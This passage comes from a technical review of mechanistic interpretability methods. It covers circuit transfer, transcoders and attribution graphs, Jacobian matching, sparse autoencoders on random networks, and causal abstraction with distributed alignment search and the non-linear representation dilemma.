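| Jaccard index between conditions | 0.366 to 0.763 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency between conditions | 0.81 to 0.97 | −0.056 |

The first column gives the range across the five Pythia models, and the second the average over the six small transformers.

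The control is simpler than a pretrained model, where mechanisms may overlap or compete. The circuits also don't record token positions. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, a transferred circuit would keep that edge at every position and hide the difference. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement again found broad transfer between bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. This suggests that the original asymmetry arose because the rare-word circuits were larger in the copying task, not because models generally handle rare words differently.

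### Telling the two readings apart

The two studies can both be right, since one changed the structure of the prompts and the other changed only the frequency of the words. A model could plausibly need different steps to find the first and eighth objects in a list, but the same steps to copy rare and common words. The studies still differ on how much a failed transfer proves. The copying experiments show that a circuit can do worse on another condition without a second mechanism, for example because the search kept fewer edges. The 86 one-way transfers in the data-driven study are therefore weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

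The seven double failures are harder to explain by circuit size, because the larger circuit of a pair would normally still work for the smaller one's variant. An unstable search could still have caused them. The study estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't show how much a circuit would change if the search used different prompts. Finding several circuits for each variant, each from a different set of prompts, would measure this. If circuits for the same variant transfer to one another and circuits for different variants do not, the failures reflect a difference between the variants.

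Adding the unshared edges to the shared ones would then show whether those edges help only their own variant. Even if they do, this might reflect how the search chose among redundant routes, so the best evidence would come from ablations in the full model. In the two-rule transformers, disabling the attention heads impaired copying but left recall of the memorised table intact, while disabling the MLP layers did the opposite. A similar double dissociation between two variants of entity binding would be strong evidence for separate mechanisms, if researchers also ruled out self-repair.

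Conversely, circuits can look the same even when the signals inside them differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites 2026 work by Franco and colleagues in which the same name-mover head carried different internal signals for different prompt templates while still copying the right name. A circuit made of whole heads would not show this difference.

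## Sparse replacement models and attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP layers are too large to be specific to one task, and many neurons have several unrelated meanings. Researchers have therefore begun to build circuits from *learned features*, directions in a model's activations that they find by training a separate network. The best-known result is the *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features behind a single output of a language model. The graph directly describes a *replacement model*, in which learned features replace the original's MLP layers. The graph explains the original only if both models reach the output by the same steps, so in this section faithfulness means that the two models use the same mechanism.

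### Representing activations and imitating layers

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to copy a model's activations. From an activation vector h it computes a longer list z of feature activations, and from z it reconstructs h:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The nonlinearity f sets most features to zero, and training favours a small reconstruction error with few active features. Each feature contributes a fixed direction, its column of W_dec. Researchers hope that the features separate concepts that share neurons. They label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

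A *transcoder* has the same form but is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers, which is hard to do with autoencoders. An autoencoder feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through many neurons, and the effect changes with the input because the neurons are nonlinear. Transcoder features replace those neurons, so the direct connection between two of them is a fixed weight, the dot product of the direction one feature writes and the direction the other reads. If one writes (2, 1) and the other reads (1, −1), the weight is 2 − 1 = 1.

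The new target also requires a stronger claim about the model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that an autoencoder describes a representation, so its features are a valid account of what an activation contains if they are understandable and add up to that activation. This holds even if the features are awkward for studying computation. A transcoder instead imitates a computation, and it can have understandable features and accurate outputs while computing those outputs differently from the layer it replaces. Olah admits underestimating how large a change this was when transcoders appeared.

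### How an attribution graph is made

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a^ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

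a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

JumpReLU keeps a value above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. With y^ℓ as the true MLP output, training minimises

Σ_ℓ |ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ|² + λ Σ_i tanh(c |W_dec,i| a_i)

where W_dec,i joins all the directions that feature i writes into one long vector. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

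Putting ŷ^ℓ in place of every MLP output gives the replacement model. To explain one output, the researchers adapt it to the prompt:

1. Run the original model and save its activations.
2. At each layer and token position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. These corrections become *error nodes*.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalization layers at their values from the original run.

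This *local replacement model* exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output on the prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence of faithfulness.

Freezing makes the direct interactions between features linear. Feature s contributes

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

to the input of feature t, where w_{s→t} is the weight of the connection, including any routes through the frozen attention heads. The input of t is the sum of these contributions before its threshold applies. For example, if s has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. If another feature contributes −0.4 and an error node 0.9, the input of t is 2. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph cannot explain the last 0.9.

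Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the edges' absolute values and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If M is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of one node on another along all paths is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Suppose a feature supplies 0.4 of the input to an output token's logit, and another feature supplies the remaining 0.6. If the first also supplies half of the second's input, its influence on the logit is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically removes nine tenths of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and researchers combine related ones by hand into *supernodes*.

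In one example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph contains paths from the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letters in the right positions, and from there to a feature for saying "DAG".

### How well the replacement model matches

Without error nodes or freezing, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicts the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test is fairly hard because it includes only prompts that the original completes correctly with less than 80% confidence. But errors also accumulate, because each layer of the replacement receives input that earlier approximations have altered. At individual layers, the average reconstruction error is about 11.5%, with 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it is 21.7%,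 with 235 active features per token.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the mechanisms of the local replacement model and the original model by making the same change in both and measuring how the effects spread. One layer later, the two effects have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grow considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better but appear slightly less faithful on this test.

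Freezing attention leaves out how the model chooses where to attend. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but not why the model attended to that word. The older induction circuit does explain this, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is in some sense a step backward here. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph also omits how the model identified the correct option.

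Other limits come from the features. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The graph also omits inactive features, even though a feature's absence can matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. Features can also be narrower than their labels. On twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them, so a label such as "say 'during'" describes a group of more specific features.

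### A feature that the original network lacks

Olah shows how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism even for a very simple layer. The layer computes the absolute value of each input:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns the two ReLU features for each input, as it should. Olah then makes the example p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) recur in the data. With 5% repetition, the transcoder learns an extra feature,

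p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which is active on p and outputs p. The original layer has no special treatment of p, so the transcoder has memorised something that the layer did not.

The sparsity penalty favours this feature because it handles p by itself, whereas the correct mechanism needs three active features. A simple numerical example shows what the transcoder loses by using it. Let m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) be the memorising feature, which adds its value to all three outputs. The ordinary features must then be zero on p, so ReLU(x₁) becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and the features for x₂ and x₃ change in the same way.

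| First three inputs | Correct output | Memorising transcoder | Active features, correct and memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 and 1 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 and 0 |

If inputs like the last one are rare, the average error stays low. Olah found that such features require both repetition and a sparsity penalty, and that the product of the two controls whether the features appear.

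The proposed remedy uses the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. At p, increasing the first input of the original layer raises only the first output. In the memorising transcoder it raises all three, since all three depend on m. For these inputs, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's consists entirely of ones. *Jacobian matching* adds a penalty for the squared differences,

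|J_MLP − J_transcoder|²

which is 6 in this example. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive, so Olah compares their effects on random vectors instead, which gives the same result on average. The penalty removed the memorising feature, though the ordinary features for the three inputs remained slightly distorted.

The penalty in effect tests the transcoder on inputs close to the training examples, where the two mechanisms give different outputs. It cannot distinguish between two sets of features that compute the same function, because their Jacobians are equal. Olah adds that a transcoder might get around the penalty by using barely active features with large weights. An exact match may not be desirable, because a concept that shares its neurons with other concepts leaves small traces of them in the Jacobian, which a good transcoder should ignore. Olah describes the work as very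 preliminary, and it contains no results on real models.

Olah also defends transcoders on the grounds that each one has to predict the contents of the original model's residual stream after a single nonlinear step, which leaves limited room for a different mechanism. This requirement is much stricter than matching the model's final output. Similarly, a program that had to match a sorting algorithm's memory after every operation would probably have to be the same algorithm. However, the absolute-value example shows that a transcoder can still use a different mechanism within a step.

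### Steps that cross-layer transcoders skip

The defence is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because a single feature can predict the result of several steps in the original model. To test this, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer network by hand in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*. The network computes whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them.

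A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without any active features in the second layer. Its eight active features in the first layer formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. An ordinary transcoder, trained separately for each layer, recovered the combining step. Lange and colleagues attribute this difference to the sparsity penalty, which applies to the length of a feature's concatenated output vectors. If a feature writes equally long vectors to N layers, that length grows only with √N, so writing to four layers incurs about twice the penalty of writing to one. Using separate features for later steps would incur a larger penalty.

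They looked for the same tendency in real models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had no such imbalance. The two kinds of transcoder also produced different graphs of how Gemma-2-2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no corresponding features and made the completion look like pure memorisation.

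The steering result is good evidence that the verb features affect the output. But nobody knows the true circuit, and Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be correct. Penalizing each layer's output separately might remove the incentive. One reader who had tried a similar penalty on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

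Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk themselves. Their cross-layer graphs have an average path length of 2.3, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders, partly because they merge similar features that repeat from layer to layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", however, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction, so it is unfaithful if the original model works that way.

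### Reconstructing a layer and replacing it

A transcoder with low reconstruction error can still make a poor replacement model, because later layers may not use much of what it reconstructs. Suppose an MLP output differs from its average by (1, 3), and later layers use only the first number. Predicting the average would give a squared error of 10. Approximating the difference as (0, 3) reduces the error to 1 but loses the number that later layers use, whereas (1, 0) leaves the model's behaviour unchanged despite an error of 9.

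Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found such a difference in practice. They measured reconstruction by the *fraction of variance unexplained*, which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for always guessing the average. They measured replacement by the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the original and replacement models. As an alternative to transcoders, they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer, typically 32 to 128 per token, and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two features.

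On its own, this pruning worked badly, leaving more than 100% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 3 4B. With a trained linear correction to each layer's output, the pruned neurons had lower KL divergence than transcoders but still had substantially higher reconstruction error. Adding more terms to the correction improved reconstruction but not KL divergence. The pattern held across models, which suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on behaviour. The comparison may favour neurons somewhat, because their correction was trained partly on KL divergence and the published transcoders apparently received no such adjustment.

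The same study provides a follow-up to Olah's work on real models, though it uses Jacobians to measure faithfulness and does not test Jacobian matching as a remedy. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of one neuron. They then compared Jacobians by cosine similarity in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

| Features included | Similarity to the MLP layer's Jacobian |
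|---|---|
| All transcoder features | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All other features | about 0.05 |

The low values are partly unavoidable, since a few dozen active features cannot reproduce the Jacobian of a layer with thousands of neurons. But in late layers, pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders and came close to the best possible score for that number of features. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the neuron features that correspond to a known group of arithmetic neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

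The remaining features were less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starting points, and only about 22,000 features recurred. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, and about half of the recurring features were neuron features. In this type of transcoder, many of the other features had also stayed close to their random starting directions.

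Transcoder features still capture some concepts that single neurons miss, and neurons are hard to interpret at moderate activations. In Gemma 3 4B, when a transcoder feature was selected for a common two-word phrase, the example that activated it most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. This almost never happened for selected neurons. But a phrase feature may accurately describe the text without being a step in the model's computation, and the Jacobian results suggest that this happens often. Those results cover small changes in dense models of up to 27 billion parameters, mostly with per-layer transcoders. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that relied more on writing to later layers resembled neurons less, which is preliminary support for Lange and colleagues' concern.

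### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomization test used on saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version kept the trained token embeddings, another randomized these too, and a third used the models' weights from before training. A control replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so a repeated token had a different vector each time.

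A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples. To score the feature, a language model then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in passages showed where the feature was active. In Pythia-6.9b, features from trained and random networks scored about equally well, while those from the noise control scored near chance. Several reconstruction measures were also similar between trained and random networks. The gap was larger in small models.

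Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while features from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A feature that responds to a single token is easy to explain, so it can score well without reflecting anything the network has learned.

Earlier studies had found clearer differences. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that automated scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which is consistent with the larger gap in small models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language is an easier case for a random network because individual words already correspond to concepts and each appears only occasionally. A random network can preserve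 this structure, so an autoencoder that finds it may be describing the network correctly. Yona and Greenfeld made much the same point about digit images.

The results therefore count against the scores more than against sparse autoencoders. The study's title, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites as "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", has accordingly changed to refer only to the metrics. The results do not directly concern transcoders, but attribution graphs also depend on labels that people or models derive from examples, and a clear label is not evidence that a feature is part of the learned computation.

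### Interventions on the original model

The best defence of attribution graphs is that researchers can test them on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a well-known example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a "Texas" feature leads to the answer "Austin". When researchers suppressed that feature and inserted a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". A replacement model that badly misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that don't appear in such tests.

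Ameisen and colleagues ran many such tests, usually by reversing the sign of a group of features. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The last digit changed but the approximate size did not, as expected from the graph. In a more systematic test, they ablated individual features and measured the effects on later ones. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores.

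However, the interventions kept attention patterns fixed, so they do not test effects through attention. They often changed several features at once, in a layer chosen because it gave the largest effect. Such tests can confirm the direction of an effect, but not the graph's much more detailed predictions.

Intervening on random features as a comparison helps show whether an effect is specific to the chosen features. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is". They identified features for the coming word, "accountant", and multiplied them by five when a model had wrongly chosen "a". This made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random active features did not help. Setting random features to zero sometimes harmed performance, so a loss of performance is weaker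 evidence of a specific effect than a gain.

Šekrst and Geld conclude that interventions reduce the dependence on the replacement model but do not remove it, because the features still come from the transcoder. Olah's example shows why it matters where researchers intervene. Removing the memorising feature's output from the original layer would affect later layers exactly as the transcoder predicts, even though the original has no such feature. Setting the first input to zero would expose the error, because the transcoder predicts that all three outputs disappear, but in the original only the first does. Tests of how one feature affects another are therefore better evidence of mechanism than tests of a feature's effect on the answer.

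Neither kind of test will reveal a missing step if researchers change only features that appear in the graph. To find the missing step in Lange and colleagues' two-layer network, researchers would also have to block what the first layer passes to the second. If the cross-layer transcoder described the network correctly, this block would not change the answer, but in the original network it does.

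## Causal abstraction as a test of the algorithm

In *causal abstraction*, researchers start with an algorithm that the network might be running, whereas to make an attribution graph they start with the network and interpret what their search finds. They change values inside both the algorithm and the network and check whether the two respond in the same way. The algorithm is faithful if its mechanism matches the network's. This test is stricter than an ablation score because the algorithm has to predict the output after every change. However, a pass proves less the more freely researchers may translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and with complete freedom it proves almost nothing.

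### Interventions on an algorithm and a network

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published an influential definition of causal abstraction in 2019. Atticus Geiger and others developed the theory for neural networks, most fully in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In this theory, the algorithm and the network are both *causal models*, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones. An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, overriding its rule, and lets everything after it respond. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the main condition as

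τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Applying i to the network and then translating with τ must give the same result as applying ω(i) to the algorithm. In a *constructive* abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and the groups don't overlap.

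Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs stand in the same relation, (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. For inputs of 0 and 1, a small network adapted from the one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand can do the task:

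h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

z = |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄|

The network outputs yes when z = 0. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ together represent the first comparison, and h₃ and h₄ the second. An *interchange intervention* tests this by running the network on one input, the *base*, while giving h₁ and h₂ the values they have on another input, the *source*. The same swap in the algorithm replaces the result of the first comparison.

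| Run | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | z | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 0) | Yes | Yes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 1) | No | No | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | No | Yes | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | No |

After the swap, the algorithm has one "no" and one "yes", so it predicts "no", and the network also outputs "no". This pair of inputs is informative because the network outputs "yes" for both, so the swap would have changed nothing if h₁ and h₂ had carried only the final answer.

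A single success is still weak evidence. A researcher who wrongly assigned h₁ and h₃ to the first comparison would get the same result from this swap. The source (0, 1, 0, 1) exposes the mistake. Its values of h₁ and h₃ are both 0, so the network keeps answering yes, while the algorithm predicts no. Researchers therefore perform many swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

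IIA = (1/N) Σ_n 1[network's output after swap n = algorithm's output after swap n]

The bracket counts 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores about 50%.

Activation patching performs the same operation on the network, but patching studies usually measure how far the output moves, whereas here the algorithm specifies what each output should be. *Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a related test that measures how much of the model's performance survives replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis is correct. It replaces an activation with one from another input on which, according to the hypothesis, that part of the network has the same value. It also replaces whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. In the example, the first pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both unequal, so exchanging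 their values of h₁ and h₂ should not change the answer, and it doesn't, because h₁ + h₂ is 1 in both cases.

### Variables spread over several neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. In the original experiments on a network trained for the equality task, researchers found no groups of neurons that fitted the algorithm. They did find a fit after rotating the space of a layer's activations.

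A case with two neurons shows why rotation helps. Let n₁ = a + b and n₂ = a − b, where a and b are the variables of the algorithm. A base input with a = 1 and b = 0 has activations (1, 1), and a source input with a = 0 and b = 1 has activations (1, −1). Moving only a from the source to the base should give a = 0 and b = 0, with activations (0, 0). But copying n₁ leaves the base unchanged, and copying n₂ turns it into the source. Because a equals (n₁ + n₂) ÷ 2, it lies along a diagonal, and a researcher has to swap that quantity while holding b, or (n₁ − n₂) ÷ 2, fixed.

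The function that converts activations into such coordinates is the *alignment map*, φ. It has to be invertible, so that the modified coordinates can return to the network as activations:

h_new = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_base), φ(h_source)))

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds φ by training:

1. Choose a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable of the algorithm.
2. Draw base and source inputs, and compute the algorithm's answer after the swap.
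3. Perform the swap in the network through φ, and measure how far the network's output is from that answer.
4. Adjust φ by gradient descent, with the network's own weights fixed, and repeat.
5. Measure IIA on inputs that played no part in the training.

The training signal in step 3 is the algorithm's answer, so the search favours any map that makes the network give that answer, whether or not the network normally uses the coordinates involved.

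### The subspace illusion

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a patch to a subspace (one direction, or a few, in a layer's activations) can change behaviour through a normally inactive pathway. They called this an *interpretability illusion*. It requires one direction that separates the inputs by some feature but that no later layer uses, and a second that has the same value on all the inputs, but where changing that value would affect later layers.

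Let u and v be the coordinates along these directions. Suppose u is −1 on the base and 1 on the source, while v is 0 on both. Patching u alone does nothing because nothing reads it, and patching v alone does nothing because both inputs have the same v. But consider a patch along the diagonal between them. The inputs differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1). The patch moves the base to

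(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Now v is 1, and the output changes. The diagonal appears to carry the feature to the output, although in normal runs the network may compute the behaviour elsewhere.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a central point of their reply is that a network can store a feature partly in the *null space*, the set of directions that a later layer ignores. Suppose that normal inputs produce (u, v) values of either (−1, −1) or (1, 1), and the next layer reads only v. The network then keeps the feature along the diagonal, even though u has no effect on the output. Swapping along the diagonal turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), which is also an ordinary state of the network. A patch is therefore not wrong merely because it uses the null space. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions might come from particular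 ways of evaluating patches, and that the verdict depends on how a cause is defined.

The two numerical cases differ in whether v varies with the feature in normal runs, which researchers can measure. In the first case, the patch produces (0, 1), which no normal input produces. Grant and colleagues later made a similar distinction between interventions that harmlessly use the null space and *pernicious* ones that activate representations outside the normal range.

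That measurement does not settle the disagreement over causes. The diagonal is a cause in both examples if "cause" means that changing a subspace changes the output, but only in the second example if it means that the subspace produced the output in the unmodified run. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns more generally that an observed effect may reflect the intervention procedure itself. For a claim about mechanism, the second meaning seems the relevant one, and IIA alone does not test it.

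### Any algorithm in any network

Makelov and colleagues' problem arises even with rotations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation, or even linear, and some networks appear to store information in nonlinear ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

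1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a separate neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

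The first four assumptions are fairly mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second, ignoring rounding. The third can fail because some language models have tokens they can never rank first, but this seems rare. The theorem covers swaps of values produced by running the network on real inputs, which are the swaps researchers make in practice.

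The proof relies on how φ behaves outside normal runs. The inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and φ maps the activations for input k to the coordinates (k, k). The first coordinate stands for the result of comparing the first pair, and the second for everything else. Without an intervention, φ⁻¹ maps (k, k) back to the original activations, so the network answers correctly by the fifth assumption.

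Swapping the first coordinate from input 7 into input 3 gives (7, 3), which never occurs in a normal run, so its activations under φ⁻¹ are not yet determined. Because the pair identifies both inputs, it determines the algorithm's answer after the swap. If that answer is "no", the proof sets φ⁻¹(7, 3) to some unused activations that make the network output "no". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and because networks are continuous functions, there are infinitely many. Doing this for every mixed pair gives an IIA of 100%. The full proof handles several variables and works through the layers one at a time.

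The alignment map in this construction is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an output. The construction relies on the map's freedom on activations that no input produces, much as the theorem on attribution scores relied on the model's freedom between the baseline and the input.

This proves that a map exists, but it does not guarantee that training can find the map from limited examples, or that a map found this way would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues compare their construction to extreme overfitting.

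### Alignments with untrained networks

They therefore tested what DAS finds in practice when allowed more complex maps. The nonlinear maps were reversible networks, which are invertible by design and can be made more flexible by adding or widening layers. The linear maps were rotations (strictly, orthogonal matrices), as in the original method. In a third condition, the researchers used no map and searched directly for suitable neurons.

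The first task was the equality task, in which each of the four inputs was a list of four numbers. Small three-layer networks learned to solve it almost perfectly. The hypotheses were three algorithms. The first computes both comparisons before the final answer, the second computes only the left comparison first, and the third copies the first input and then computes the answer in a single step. With linear maps, IIA for the two comparison algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer. A researcher would normally conclude that the network had by then combined the comparisons into an answer. But with a ten-layer nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, which removed the evidence for that conclusion.

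Nonlinear maps could also find the algorithm in an untrained, randomly initialised network. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA for the algorithm with both comparisons in the best of five runs. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores too.

The copying algorithm was an exception. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the activations apparently contain the first input. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their reversible network lacked the capacity to learn the required map. A particular search can therefore fail to find an alignment that exists.

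The second task was indirect object identification, on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the answer. Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task.

| Model | Can it do the task? | Alignment with a complex nonlinear map |
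|---|---|---|
| Any size, random weights | No | Near-perfect |
| 31M and 70M, trained | No | Succeeds, but with lower IIA |
| 160M and 410M, trained | Yes | Near-perfect |

The trained 31M and 70M models aligned less well than their random versions. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of such small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to use.

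These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The map leaves normal runs unchanged, so an untrained model still fails at the task without an intervention. If the model gives the right answers after a swap, this is because the trained map has selected activations that lead to them.

The 410M model's training history supports the same point. The model began to learn the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every step, including the start. Maps with one or two layers reached it only as training advanced. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

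How well these alignments generalise is less clear. They worked on test prompts that the search had not seen, which rules out memorisation of whole prompts. But when the training and test prompts used different names, IIA on the test prompts was low. The learned map depended on particular names, whereas the ABAB–ABBA algorithm works the same way for any names. A test set with new names is therefore a much better check than one with new combinations of the old names. Another useful control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, as in the randomization test for saliency maps.

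### Which maps should count as evidence

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores in other ways, but if they allow every map, they can find any algorithm in any network. Between these extremes, nobody has a principled rule for weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

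An earlier dispute concerned *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A complex probe may succeed because it has itself learned the property, and a simple one may miss information that is there. Researchers proposed measuring how well the probe could memorise arbitrary labels, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, or preferring probes that allow a short description of the data, but the field never agreed on a remedy. Many researchers hoped that interventions would avoid the problem because they test what a network uses and not just what it contains. The random-network results show that a flexible intervention has the same weakness as a complex probe.

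Some evidence favours linear maps. Sutter and colleagues lean towards a linear account of the 410M Pythia model because linear maps followed its performance most closely, but they cannot justify this preference formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may partly learn the task. Geiger and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although examples exist in small recurrent networks.

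Part of this disagreement is about terms. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as nonlinear, while Geiger and colleagues cite the same research as evidence of features that are linear but span several dimensions. A linear map is enough to swap the whole plane containing the circle, so this case does not require researchers to allow nonlinear maps.

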